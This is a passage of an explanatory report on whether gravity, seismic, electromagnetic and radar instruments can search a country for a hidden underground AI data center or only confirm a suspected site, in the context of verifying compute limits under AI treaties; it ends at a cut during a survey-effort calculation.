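# Wide-Area Search and Site Confirmation in the Geophysical Detection of Hidden Facilities

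## Finding a hidden facility and confirming one

Geophysical detection of hidden facilities uses instruments that measure physical properties of the ground to find or examine concealed tunnels, bunkers and halls. Most of the instruments come from mineral exploration, civil engineering and earthquake science. Surveyors in those fields usually have permission to be on the land and a fair idea of where to look, but military and intelligence users often lack both. US agencies classify the work as measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT). *MASINT* (2022), a short primer by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), explains that the things geophysical sensors measure include vibrations, magnetic and electric fields and disturbances of gravity, and that these measurements can reveal activities that include the construction of underground facilities.

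The methods fall into five families:

- Gravity instruments measure the very slight weakening of the Earth's pull above a cavity, where air has replaced rock.
- Magnetic and electromagnetic instruments pick up steel, electric currents and running machinery, or send low-frequency fields into the ground and record how a cavity distorts them.
- Seismic and acoustic instruments record vibrations, which may come from pumps and drills inside the facility or from a blast that the surveyors set off themselves.
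- Radar works either from the surface, by sending radio pulses into the ground and timing the echoes, or from orbit, by comparing images from different dates to measure small movements of the ground (radar interferometry, or InSAR).
- Surface imaging, in visible or infrared light, shows what an underground facility leaves above ground, such as a portal (a tunnel entrance), a heap of excavated rock or a plume of warm exhaust.

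Some of these methods work only while the facility is operating. Duckworth's *Counter Underground Facilities* describes a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program for passive acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic monitoring, which relies on signals from activity inside the facility. Such monitoring would record nothing from a finished hall with the power off, but a gravity survey could still, in principle, detect the missing rock.

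### Four tasks that "detection" runs together

In 1995, Advanced Power Technologies tested a low-frequency electromagnetic method on a tunnel in Texas that had been dug for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator. The tunnel was 5 meters wide and 55 to 60 meters down, and it showed up in the data at about the right depth, but the crew already knew where it was and had set up there. In *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, a report for DARPA, Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) put the word "finding" in quotation marks when they described this trial, and they wanted field tests harder than known tunnels in known geology. They wrote it as members of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Their caution applies to many reports that an instrument can "detect" tunnels, because the word covers at least four tasks and an instrument that is good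 at one can be useless at another.

Wide-area search means looking for a facility across a region or country without knowing where it might be. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large data centers, does this for peaceful purposes by searching satellite images of the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes the group's concern that, while large centers tend to get reported, many below 100 megawatts do not, and together these could hold a lot of computing power.

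In location, the searcher already has good reason to think that a facility exists and has to find its position. From 1974 on, the US and South Korean armies hunted for tunnels that North Korea had dug under the demilitarized zone. According to Happer and colleagues, defectors often supplied the cue (information from another source about where to look), and the armies then used drilling rigs and borehole sensors mainly to find the tunnel's precise position.

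Site confirmation tests whether a facility exists at a place already under suspicion, such as a patch of seabed where a buoy has picked up a hum. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that a listening buoy within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers could detect the steady hum of a submerged data center's transformers, at 100 or 120 hertz. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the monitor would probably have to send an underwater vehicle to image the seabed with sonar to learn whether the source is a data center.

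Characterization means learning the size, shape, equipment or purpose of a facility whose location is known. In *Indirect Measurement of Underground Facility Expansion/Extent*, Champion, Dahlke and colleagues describe methods they are developing at the Nevada National Security Site, a US government test area, to estimate an underground facility's size and whether it is growing. The methods use the routes that internet traffic takes and comparisons of earlier and later maps of the ground surface.

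The distinction between confirming a facility and characterizing it matters more for data centers than for most targets. Geophysical instruments detect anomalies, which are places where a measured quantity differs from its surroundings, and a mine, a storage cavern and a computing hall can produce much the same anomaly. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sensing underground construction may not be enough on its own to distinguish a data center from other works. For most of these instruments, then, confirming a site means establishing that it has a cavity of about the expected size, perhaps with machinery running in it. Someone may have to go inside to find out what the machinery does.

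### Why states build underground

States build facilities underground to protect and conceal them. Happer and colleagues trace the building boom of the 1990s to the 1991 Gulf War, when governments saw that precision-guided weapons could destroy almost anything above ground. By the time of their study, states had built hundreds of underground installations and were building many more. Overhead images may help to find a buried site, but they reveal little about its function. According to Frederickson's *Threat Countries Continue to Integrate the Subterranean Environment into their National Planning*, which gives a US Army view, Russia and China also use underground space to blunt ground attacks, hinder intelligence collection and preserve important capabilities in a war.

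Data center operators now have their own reason to seek protection, because Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists underground construction as a possible defense, but cautions that it is expensive and may not help if the attacker targets the power supply instead. In October 2026, the Russian trade outlet ServerNews reported in *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* that Traysar, which builds underground military infrastructure, had partnered with the computing firm Armada to put AI hardware underground for the US military, using a truck-mounted drilling rig.

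None of these projects needs to be kept secret from arms inspectors. The motive to hide a data center, rather than armor it, comes from the prospect of limits on AI. Most proposed limits work through computing power, or compute, because training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building and check what they are doing, but they can't do this in a building they don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that if hidden sites stay hidden, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

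*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a training cluster as an industrial installation that consumes power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. These features may make a cluster hard to miss. Daley thinks an agreement could oblige its operator to hand over usage logs, but someone must first identify the installation. He calls a clandestine cluster "a detection problem."

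Building underground is a serious option for a cheating state, but it is one of several. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites more likely than underwater ones, largely because big training runs need constant repair and technicians can reach a rack in a mine more easily than one on the seabed. They cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. But they think disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building is easier still, and geophysical instruments are little help in finding one disguised that way.

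Interest in this subject is recent and no longer confined to specialists. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, explored how the two countries could check each other's commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests using satellite or aerial images to identify hidden data centers, especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

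### The reference case

Whether a method can search a territory for a hidden facility or only confirm a suspected one depends on the size of both the facility and the territory. The example here is a country of 9.6 million square kilometers, about the area of China and close to that of the United States. A hall of 100,000 cubic meters lies at an unknown location in the country, 100 meters deep in rock. It holds 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws about 130 megawatts.

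The power figure of 1.3 kilowatts per chip comes from Scher and Thiergart, who base it on Nvidia's data sheet for H100 servers. Other estimates fall on either side of it. Teague and colleagues estimate about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 for the whole cluster, including the rest of the servers and the network switches. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, which scales to 100 megawatts for 100,000. An error of this size would not change any conclusion about searching a country, but progress in hardware might. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. After two years, the same compute would need only about 50 megawatts. A figure based on the H100 therefore makes the search look easier than it would be if the builder had newer chips, because the facility would then draw less power.

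The volume is less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten give roughly 2,000 square meters for a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (10,000 H100-equivalents), a figure they credit to Joshua Clymer's work on recognizing data centers in satellite images. Ten times as many chips at the same density would need 20,000 square meters, such as a room 100 meters by 200. With an assumed ceiling height of 5 meters, the volume is 100,000 cubic meters. This figure leaves out access tunnels and perhaps much of the cooling plant and electrical equipment that a buried site would need, so a real complex would probably be larger. Its builders would also be more likely to dig parallel galleries with pillars between them than to cut a single room 100 meters wide in rock. Because galleries would spread the same volume over more ground and weaken its peak effect on surface gravity, the reference case's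 single room is another assumption that makes detection easier.

A depth of 100 meters is realistic. The Intacture data center, which opened in June 2026 in a working mine in the Italian Dolomites, is at that depth, according to ServerNews' *Первый ЦОД, построенный в действующей шахте, открылся в Доломитовых Альпах* (2026). But it cost about 50 million euros, a tiny fraction of the price of 100,000 H100s, so it is not a precedent for a facility of that scale.

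Seen from above, the hall occupies 0.02 square kilometers. That is one part in 480 million of the country.

### The claim and what would refute it

Koopmanschap and Barten call geophysical sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool." This section tests a slightly more careful claim, that most methods of sensing below the surface can help confirm a facility at a suspected site but cannot search a country for one. The claim excludes surface imaging, which covers wide areas but shows only what reaches the surface.

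The claim is plausible but less well supported than its confident wording suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the ODNI primer for it, but the primer describes what the discipline measures and what it is for, and does not make the claim. They also say that they did not analyze geophysical methods in detail. Happer and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared ten approaches, from power-line sensors to gravity instruments, and concluded that "most if not all techniques are really quite short-range." But their 1999 study was mainly about how to characterize facilities rather than how to find them, and instruments have improved since, so each method needs to be examined separately.

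One good counterexample would seriously weaken the claim, but it would have to be a method with three properties. First, it would need a wide swath (the width of ground in which one pass of the instrument can detect the target), because a national survey with a narrow swath requires millions of kilometers of travel. Second, it would need to produce few false alarms, which are anomalies reported as possible facilities where there are none. Even one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometers would leave inspectors with 9,600 places to visit in a search of 9.6 million square kilometers. Third, it would have to work from orbit or from across a border, since a state that is hiding something has no reason to let foreign crews walk or fly over its mountains.

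Gravity gradiometry, which measures how gravity changes from one point to the next, looks like the strongest candidate. Happer and colleagues calculated that an instrument 100 meters up could detect a tunnel of 5 meters' radius at a depth of 45 meters, and they thought gradiometers on drones could become a powerful way to identify underground facilities. But a drone at that height is inside the country's airspace, so the method requires the state's consent. Even with consent, its value for search depends on how quickly the signal fades with the hall's depth and horizontal distance from the flight line.

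## How close an instrument must come to sense a buried hall

How strongly a buried hall disturbs gravity depends mainly on how much rock its builders removed and how far away the instrument is. In the reference case they removed 100,000 cubic meters. At 2,700 kilograms per cubic meter, a typical density for granite, the missing mass is 2.7 × 10⁸ kilograms, or 270,000 tonnes. If the void is compact (small compared with its distance from the instrument), gravity directly above it is weaker by

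Δg = GM/r²

Here G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in metric units, M is the missing mass, and r is the distance from the instrument to the center of the void. The anomaly is about 180 microgal at 100 meters and 20 microgal at 300 meters. A microgal is about a billionth of ordinary gravity.

A gradiometer measures the gradient of gravity, usually by comparing readings from two or more sensors a short distance apart. Directly above a compact void, the vertical gradient is 2GM/r³, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth, while the gravity anomaly falls only to a quarter. The unit of gradient is the eotvos (E), equal to 0.1 microgal per meter.

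The hall is 100 meters by 200 with a 5-meter ceiling, too spread out to treat as a compact mass from 100 meters away. Much of the missing rock lies off to the side, where it affects the vertical pull less. Modeling the hall as a flat sheet instead lowers the calculated anomaly at 100 meters by about a third and the gradient by more than half. Beyond 300 meters the shape hardly matters.

| Distance to the hall | Gravity anomaly, compact void | Gravity anomaly, flat room | Gradient, compact void | Gradient, flat room |
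| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 180 microgal | 116 microgal | 36 E | 16 E |
| 200 m | 45 microgal | 39 microgal | 4.5 E | 3.4 E |
| 300 m | 20 microgal | 19 microgal | 1.3 E | 1.2 E |
| 1 km | 1.8 microgal | 1.8 microgal | 0.04 E | 0.04 E |

### Standing still and moving

A gravity meter can't distinguish a change in gravity from the acceleration of the vehicle carrying it, so in 1999 Happer and colleagues put the precision of a moving meter at about 1 milligal (1,000 microgal). A stationary meter could reach about 10 microgal, and perhaps 1 with very careful use. By those figures, a crew could easily measure the hall's anomaly with a stationary meter directly above it, but would miss it while driving or flying over.

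Stationary meters are somewhat better now. *Joint gravity survey using an absolute atom gravimeter and relative gravimeters* (2025) lists a resolution of 1 microgal and a standard deviation below 5 microgals for a field instrument that uses a cloud of cold atoms as its falling weight. In *Field-Deployable Hybrid Gravimetry* (2026), surveyors kept an atomic meter in a container as a reference for portable spring meters, which let them survey 24 square kilometers of tropical terrain with microgal accuracy in seven days.

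At this level, other errors matter as much as the gravity meter. Gravity weakens with height, and *Falcon vs FTG* (van Galder, 2023) equates an average height error of 1.32 meters in one ground survey with 0.41 milligal. Misjudging a station's height by half a meter therefore causes an error about as large as the hall's anomaly. Spring meters also drift. *Subterranean Information from Gravity*, Legge's article in the Australian Army Journal, gives a rate of about 20 microgal a day for common commercial models. One day's drift thus equals the hall's anomaly at 300 meters.

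Moving meters have improved more, but not enough to sense the hall. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a stability of 0.67 milligal within a run for an atomic meter in the passenger cabin of a 29-meter ship. On a road at 100 kilometers an hour, the repeatability was only about 6.3 milligal. Aircraft can do better with a gradiometer, from whose measurements analysts can calculate gravity. *Noise and repeatability of airborne gravity gradiometry* (Christensen, Dransfield and Van Galder, 2015) reports errors of 0.10 to 0.18 milligal in gravity calculated this way from flights 70 meters above the ground. That is five to ten times better than the 1999 figure. But from that height the hall would be 170 meters away, and its anomaly would be only 0.05 to 0.06 milligal, well below the error.

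### Depth blurs the anomaly

A deeper hall produces a weaker and wider anomaly. For a compact void, the region where the anomaly exceeds half its peak is about one and a half times as wide as the void is deep, or roughly 150 meters across at a depth of 100 meters and 460 meters at a depth of 300. For the vertical gradient, that region is only about as wide as the void is deep, so gradiometers give a sharper picture.

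Legge compares a gravity survey to a camera that is always out of focus. A lens or an antenna can focus light or radio waves from a distant object, but no known material bends gravity, so nobody can build a gravity lens. His rule of thumb is that the finest detail a survey can resolve is about as large as the distance to the source. In his example, a survey of a road tunnel 20 meters underground in Canberra, more measuring points would not have sharpened the edges.

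Sensitivity alone would suggest a much longer range than blurring allows. By another of Legge's rules, current meters can detect 100 kilograms at 1 meter and 10,000 kilograms at 10 meters, with the smallest detectable mass increasing as the square of the distance. For the hall's 270,000 tonnes, the rule gives a range of 1.6 kilometers. But at that distance the anomaly would be less than 1 microgal high and about 2.5 kilometers wide, and many gradual changes in the rock could produce the same anomaly.

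Surveyors can infer little about an anomaly's cause from its size. *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of a small wood behind a building at the researchers' institute in China, where they had noticed an underground entrance and suspected a civil air-defense tunnel. An ordinary gravimeter measured an anomaly of about 150 microgal, close to what the reference hall would produce. The cause turned out to be a basement room and a water reservoir, together about 15 meters long, under roughly half a meter of soil. Surveyors could distinguish this anomaly from the hall's by its width, but only if they took readings well out to both sides.

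### Vibrations, magnetic fields and induced currents

As vibrations spread out from a machine, their amplitude falls in inverse proportion to distance, more slowly than gravity does. The ground also absorbs a fixed fraction of the amplitude for every wavelength traveled. According to Happer and colleagues, a machine that puts 1 watt of vibration into the ground moves it at about 2.5 micrometers per second at a distance of 100 meters, before absorption. At 1 kilometer, spreading alone would reduce this to 0.25 micrometers per second. A geophone, the standard ground vibration sensor, has a noise level of about 0.003 micrometers per second in a band 1 hertz wide, so it could easily detect the machine at that distance if the rock absorbed nothing.

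In practice, absorption sets the limit. Near the surface, soil and rock have a quality factor, Q, of about 10 to 30. Absorption cuts a vibration's amplitude to about 4 percent of its starting value after Q wavelengths. At 250 hertz, the top of the band that interested Happer and colleagues, a wavelength is about 2 meters in soil and 20 meters in solid rock. They concluded that to record the highest frequencies reliably, sensors must be within 20 to 60 meters of the source in soil and 200 to 600 meters in rock.

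Lower frequencies travel farther. The same rule puts the range of a transformer's 100-hertz hum at 500 to 1,500 meters in solid rock, but only 50 to 150 meters in soil. Water absorbs much less sound, which helps explain why Teague and colleagues estimated a range of several kilometers for the same hum from a submerged data center. However, low-frequency sources are harder to locate because the wavelengths are longer.

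Magnetic fields fade as quickly as the gravity gradient. From far enough away, most electrical machinery looks like a magnetic dipole, a source with two opposite poles like a bar magnet, and a dipole's field falls with the cube of the distance. A current of 1 ampere around a loop of 1 square meter produces a field of 10⁻¹⁶ tesla at 1 kilometer, about one 500-billionth of the Earth's field. Even so, Happer and colleagues thought that commercial coils could detect such a field by averaging for about 100 seconds. Natural magnetic noise from lightning and the upper atmosphere was a more serious obstacle, and nobody had good figures for the field that a real facility would produce. Because of the cube law, a source must also be a thousand times stronger to be detectable ten times farther away.

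These estimates are for the alternating fields of running machinery, which an operator can reduce with shielding. Searching for the steady magnetism of steel in the hall is less promising still, because natural variation in the rocks hides it. (Power lines are an exception to the short range, since they are long and run above ground, and aircraft can trace them.)

Surveyors looking for cavities send low-frequency electromagnetic fields into the ground, where the fields weaken exponentially with depth. The distance over which they fall to about a third, called the skin depth, is roughly 500 × √(ρ/f) meters, where ρ is the resistivity of the ground in ohm-meters and f is the frequency in hertz. At 1,000 hertz, the skin depth is 500 meters in resistive granite and 50 meters in conductive shale.

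A field that reaches the cavity still has to produce a measurable response at the surface. Happer and colleagues report that, in mineral exploration experience, surveyors can detect a structure from up to about three times its diameter away. Advanced Power Technologies hoped to double or triple that range, and located a mine tunnel in Alaska that was 2.5 meters wide and 25 meters down, in very uniform rock. But its crew placed detectors 4 meters apart, and a search would need them over the entire suspect area. Happer and colleagues also pointed out that a layer of chicken wire on the ground would defeat the method.

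### The scorecard of 1999

Happer and colleagues summarized their ten approaches by what each could reveal and from how far away.

| Method | What it can reveal | Working distance | Outlook in 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagery and change detection | Portals, shape | Aircraft or satellite | Promising |
| Power line monitoring | Current and voltage of machinery | About 100 m | Promising |
| Spectroscopy | Chemicals released, nuclear material | Aircraft or satellite | Promising |
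| Vibration sensing | Presence and position of machines | Laser: aircraft or satellite; geophone: up to 1 km | Promising |
| Chemical and biological sensors | Traces of chemical or biological agents | At the site only | Promising |
| Passive electromagnetic sensing | Position of machinery | About 1 km | Uncertain |
| Passive seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |
| Active seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |
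| Electromagnetic induction | Size, shape | At the site only | Not promising |
| Gravity gradiometer | Size, shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |

Every method that measures the size and shape of the cavity itself has a range of about 100 meters or less. The reference hall is 100 meters down, so an instrument with a 100-meter range would have to be on the ground almost directly above it.

Imagery, spectroscopy and laser vibrometry work from aircraft or satellites. The first two record what is on the surface or what escapes from the facility. Laser vibrometry looks more like an exception to the general rule. The operator shines a laser at a surface and measures the surface's vibration from the frequency shift of the reflected light. The contractor Litton Systems had used the technique to detect a 1-megawatt tunnel boring machine working 50 meters underground, and its studies suggested that drones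 and even satellites could monitor some kinds of target.

Happer and colleagues were impressed by this work but skeptical about using the method on bare ground. Air turbulence in daylight could raise the noise of a laser system 50 to 60 decibels above that of a geophone, a factor of 300 to 1,000 in amplitude. They called the method marginal for ground vibrations and impractical beyond a fraction of a kilometer. Small reflectors on the ground would help a good deal, but someone would have to place them there. The laser spot would also be only a meter or so in radius, so the operator would need to know where to point it.

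### The gradiometer in an aircraft

Happer and colleagues calculated the gravity gradient for an instrument 100 meters above the ground and a tunnel 5 meters in radius and 45 meters deep, assuming that the tunnel is very long. The gradient above such a tunnel is 2πGρR²/d², where ρ is the density of the ground, R the radius of the tunnel, and d the distance from the instrument to the tunnel's axis. It falls with the square of the distance rather than the cube, because an instrument farther from a long tunnel is within effective range of more of its length. The formula gives almost exactly 1 E at a distance of 145 meters in ground of 2,000 kilograms per cubic meter. Happer and colleagues took 0.5 to 1 E as the detection limit of the ship-borne and airborne instruments of their day.

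The reference hall would be even easier to detect by this standard. A drone flying 100 meters above the ground would be 200 meters from the hall, where the gradient is 3.4 to 4.5 E. An instrument with a true limit of 1 E could detect the hall from more than 200 meters above the ground.

Surveys of real terrain have not matched that limit. Christensen and colleagues flew a commercial gradiometer in a small Cessna over a test range in Western Australia, along lines 50 meters apart, and estimated the noise in three ways. Comparing two sets of sensors inside the instrument gave 4.6 E, repeating the flights gave 4.7 E, and checking against a dense ground survey gave 5.6 E. The first figure is probably a little low and the last a little high. Two of the three researchers worked for the company that flew the survey, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the noise. *Project TAIPAN* (2024) gives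 a similar figure, a resolution of a few eotvos in turbulent flight for the best classical instruments.

At the height of that aircraft, the hall's gradient would peak at 5 to 7 E, about the same as the noise. Analysts can reduce the noise by averaging over longer stretches of the flight, but they lose detail, and the noise falls only with the square root of the averaging length. The figures above are for a resolution of 150 meters. When Christensen and colleagues sharpened the resolution to 50 meters, the noise rose to 8.3 E. Repeat flights also reduce the noise if it is random. For the flat room, it would take about 20 passes over the same ground to make the signal five times the noise.

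Van Galder reports a much lower figure, a repeatability of 1.9 E for the commercial system Falcon, compared with 9.2 E for an older design. He works for the company that operates Falcon, and the two surveys he compared were in different countries. The figure is also hard to apply here because the flight lines were 500 meters apart. A hall midway between two lines would be 250 meters to the side of each, and for an aircraft flying 100 meters up, the hall's vertical gradient would be about 0.1 E. The signal falls to half its peak when the hall is 100 meters to the side of the flight line, so each line covers a swath roughly 200 meters wide.

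The second difficulty is geology, which better instruments would not remove. The test range in Western Australia is gently rolling farmland, yet it has a natural gradient anomaly of more than 80 E, over ten times what the hall would produce. Analysts can subtract broad, smooth variations, but they can't subtract natural features of about the hall's size without also removing the hall's signal. A block of rock 100 meters on each side and only 10 percent less dense than its surroundings has the same missing mass as the hall. Fractured or weathered zones and pockets of sediment can be that much less dense. Flying the same line 20 times would measure such a block more precisely but would not distinguish it from a hall.

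Defense researchers have long been interested in sensing gravity from the air. Adriaans's *Superconducting gravity gradiometers for underground target recognition* describes a Sandia National Laboratories project to develop an airborne device for finding buried structures. Beidel's *Secret tunnels can't hide from gravity* reports on a DARPA program to find and map tunnels, bunkers and caches from a helicopter or drone. Figures from commercial surveys suggest that a low-flying gradiometer might detect the reference hall under good conditions, especially if analysts already knew the local geology and suspected a particular hillside.

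### What quantum sensors change

Quantum gravity sensors use clouds of very cold atoms in free fall instead of springs and weights. Laser pulses split and recombine each cloud's matter wave, producing an interference pattern that depends on how strongly gravity accelerated the atoms. These sensors drift very little because all atoms of a given isotope are identical. A quantum gradiometer drops or launches two clouds at different heights and measures both with the same laser, so vibrations affect both readings almost equally and cancel.

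*Quantum sensing for gravity cartography* (Stray, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known field trial. A quantum gradiometer measured every half meter along an 8.5-meter line on a road between two buildings. Under the road was a utility tunnel 2 meters wide and 2 meters high, with its roof about 0.9 meters below the surface. The gradiometer detected the tunnel with a signal of about 150 E, eight times the average error.

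Each measurement consisted of 600 runs at 0.7 per second, or about 14 minutes, and they usually took three at each position. The 17 positions therefore required about 12 hours, not counting the base-station readings they used to correct for drift. They thought the same instrument on a rail or vehicle could find a similar tunnel with ten points in 15 minutes. But they knew where the tunnel was, and they had used building plans and ground-penetrating radar to predict its signal. Even so, their estimate of the depth of its center ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 meters, because a large, deep void and a smaller, shallower one can produce very similar gravity signals.

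Zhang and colleagues' trial is closer to a real inspection, because they did not know what was under the wood they surveyed. They mounted their quantum gradiometer in a minivan, stopped every 2 meters along a 16-meter line, and recorded a variation of 414 E with two distinct dips. The dips showed that the structure had two parts, which the ordinary gravimeter had not resolved. They estimated the depth of water in the reservoir at 1.81 meters, and later measured 1.85. But a light wind rocked the van enough to interrupt the measurements, and leveling the instrument took up to 5 minutes at some points. Readings on two successive days differed by 14.6 E on average, about the size of the flat room's signal at the surface.

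Stray and colleagues expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain in sensitivity to reach practical instruments within five to ten years. Range would increase much less, because it grows only with the cube root of sensitivity. Their instrument had an uncertainty of 20 E after 10 minutes. If a reliable detection requires a signal three times as large, the instrument would have to be within about 85 meters of a compact void with the hall's missing mass. A hundredfold improvement would raise that distance to about 390 meters. This would be a real advance for a crew surveying a suspected mountain, and it would make low flights more useful if the instrument kept its sensitivity in the air.

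The ship trial by Everitt and colleagues was a test of navigation, but it also shows how much natural variation in gravity a search would face. They navigated without satellite positioning by matching the gravity they measured to a map of the seabed region's natural anomalies, which kept the error to about one nautical mile for most of an 83-kilometer route. On separate survey runs, the meter recorded repeatable features of 15 to 40 milligal on a scale of about 300 meters, around a hundred times the reference hall's anomaly.

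Quantum magnetometers are nearer to routine use. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *Quantum Sensor Detects Shipwreck in ASCA-Funded Demonstration* (2026), QuantX Labs flew one on a drone along the South Australian coast and detected a known shipwreck. The article gives neither the drone's height nor the water's depth, so little can be concluded about the sensor's range. A steel ship in water is also an easier target than equipment in rock that may itself be magnetic.

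In *Quantum's Quietest Branch*, Chávez and Yao (2026) argue that these sensors are ready for military use, including mapping underground areas. But they dismiss the best-publicized claim about the sensors, that the CIA used a quantum magnetometer to detect a downed airman's heartbeat from 40 miles away. Sensors can record a heartbeat only from centimeters away and in a magnetically shielded room. Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, it would be about 2 × 10¹⁸ times weaker at 40 miles than at 5 centimeters.

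### Why a better sensor in orbit would not help

A satellite would not need permission to enter the country's airspace. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and its partners are building the first quantum gravity gradiometer for space. Quantum Computing Report describes the project as a mission to low Earth orbit with over $20 million in contracted funding. NASA JPL's *NASA Aims to Fly First Quantum Sensor for Gravity Measurements* (2025) gives a launch date near the end of the decade. The instrument will weigh about 125 kilograms and is mainly meant to test the technology. A later scientific version could be up to ten times more sensitive than classical sensors and could map aquifers and mineral deposits.

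At 500 kilometers, a typical altitude for a low orbit, the instrument would be 5,000 times as far from the hall as one on the ground above it. Because the gradient falls with the cube of distance, the hall's gradient would be 125 billion times weaker, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ E. Even with a tenfold gain in sensitivity, the instrument would be far too insensitive to detect the hall.

Resolution is a separate obstacle, and it would remain even if the sensor had no noise that anyone could measure. Mathematically, any pattern of gravity at the surface is a sum of ripples of different wavelengths. With height h, a ripple of wavelength λ weakens by the factor

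e^(−2πh/λ)

Short ripples carry the fine detail, and they fade fastest with height. At 100 meters, a ripple 200 meters long keeps about 4 percent of its strength. At 500 kilometers, it is weakened by a factor more than 6,800 digits long. Processing cannot restore it, because that would multiply any measurement error by the same factor. Ripples 1,000 kilometers long still keep about 4 percent at that height, so satellites are good at mapping mountain ranges and large bodies of groundwater.

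Satellites can map gravity in finer detail at sea by measuring the height of the water surface, which responds to the gravity below. But half the power in the satellite map that Everitt and colleagues used was at wavelengths longer than about 16 kilometers. From a ship, they found features 300 meters wide that the map didn't show.

### Claims that satellite radar can see deep structures

Imaging radar covers whole countries from orbit, so if it could show what lies deep in rock, it would refute the general claim about range. In March 2025, a team that included Corrado Malanga and Filippo Biondi announced that satellite radar data revealed shafts extending more than 600 meters beneath the pyramid of Khafre in Egypt. Lawrence Conyers, an archaeologist who specializes in ground-penetrating radar, was among those who replied that radar can't reach that deep.

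He is right about radar waves. The ones imaging satellites use may penetrate a few meters of very dry sand, but they barely penetrate damp soil or rock. This does not fully answer the claim, though. The team's method tries to measure tiny vibrations of the surface from their effect on the radar echo and to infer from them what lies below, so the waves do not need to pass through the rock. Judging the claim fairly therefore requires knowing how large the vibrations are and what information they carry.

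Happer and colleagues' material on vibrations gives reason to doubt it on both counts. The ground 50 meters above a working tunnel boring machine moved by several micrometers. If the surface moves 3 micrometers toward a satellite whose radar has a wavelength of 3 centimeters, the echo's path shortens by 1/5,000 of a wavelength. Comparisons of satellite radar images normally resolve movements of millimeters, which are hundreds of times larger. Pumps and fans in a finished facility would move the ground far less than a boring machine.

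Natural vibrations are no easier to use. Happer and colleagues thought that in most places they were too weak to image an underground structure, even with sensors on the ground, except perhaps after years of recording. Waves from distant earthquakes are mostly below 1 to 10 hertz, so their wavelengths in solid rock are 500 meters or more, much too long to outline a shaft or a hall. A blind test over deep mines whose plans the analysts had not seen could show whether a method works, and inspectors have no reason to rely on a method until it passes such a test.

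Radar can, however, detect an open tunnel from above. A pulse that enters the portal travels through the air inside and returns slightly late, which smears the echo in an ordinary image. Happer and colleagues simulated a processing method that turns this delayed echo into a bright spot and gives the distance the pulse traveled inside. The method works only if the entrance is open and faces the radar.

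## What it would take to survey a whole country

An aircraft carrying a gradiometer 100 meters above the ground covers a swath about 200 meters wide. To judge whether the aircraft could search a country, a planner has to calculate the flying time from that width and estimate how many of the recorded anomalies would be false alarms.

The first calculation comes from the Second World War. In 1942 the US Navy set up a research group to improve the hunt for German submarines in the Atlantic, and Bernard Koopman joined in 1943. His initially classified report, *Search and Screening* (1946), gave search theory its mathematical basis. The US Coast Guard, which uses the theory to plan rescues at sea, still treats the report as a classic reference in its review of the field.

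### Coverage and the chance of detection

Koopman measured the effort put into a search by its coverage:

coverage = W × v × t / A

Here W is the swath width, v the searcher's speed, t the search time and A the area of the region. The searcher sweeps an area of Wvt, so a coverage of 1 means that the area swept equals A.

Few instruments have a swath with sharp edges, so Koopman defined W as an effective width. It is the area under the curve of the chance of detection against the target's distance to either side of the track. An instrument that always detects a target within 100 meters on either side, and never beyond, has a W of 200 meters. So does one with a 50 percent chance of detection out to 200 meters on either side.

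If the target is in the region, the chance of detecting it is

P = 1 − exp(−coverage)

This is the random-search formula. Its derivation divides the searcher's track into many short pieces, each with a tiny chance of passing over the target. If the pieces fall independently, the chance that they all miss is the product of their individual chances of missing, which approaches exp(−coverage) as the pieces get shorter. A coverage of 1 gives a 63 percent chance of detection, 2 gives 86 percent and 3 gives 95 percent. Returns diminish because later tracks increasingly cross ground already swept.

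The formula assumes that the target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the region, and that the searcher spreads the effort evenly. A crew flying parallel lines should do better than the formula predicts, because its swaths don't overlap. With perfect navigation and a sharp-edged swath, a coverage of 1 would guarantee detection. The Coast Guard review therefore describes the formula as typically a lower bound for a systematic search.

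It takes no account of false alarms, and it assumes that the target has not reacted to the search. The review calls such searches one-sided, and its examples include the searches for the submarine *Scorpion* and for the hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966. Nobody chose where those objects came to rest, but a state hiding a data center can choose a site with the searchers' methods in mind.

### Three surveys of the reference country

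If aircraft carried gradiometers along lines 200 meters apart, covering 9.6 million square kilometers once would require 48 million kilometers of flying. At 1,000 kilometers a day per aircraft, that would take 48,000 aircraft-days.

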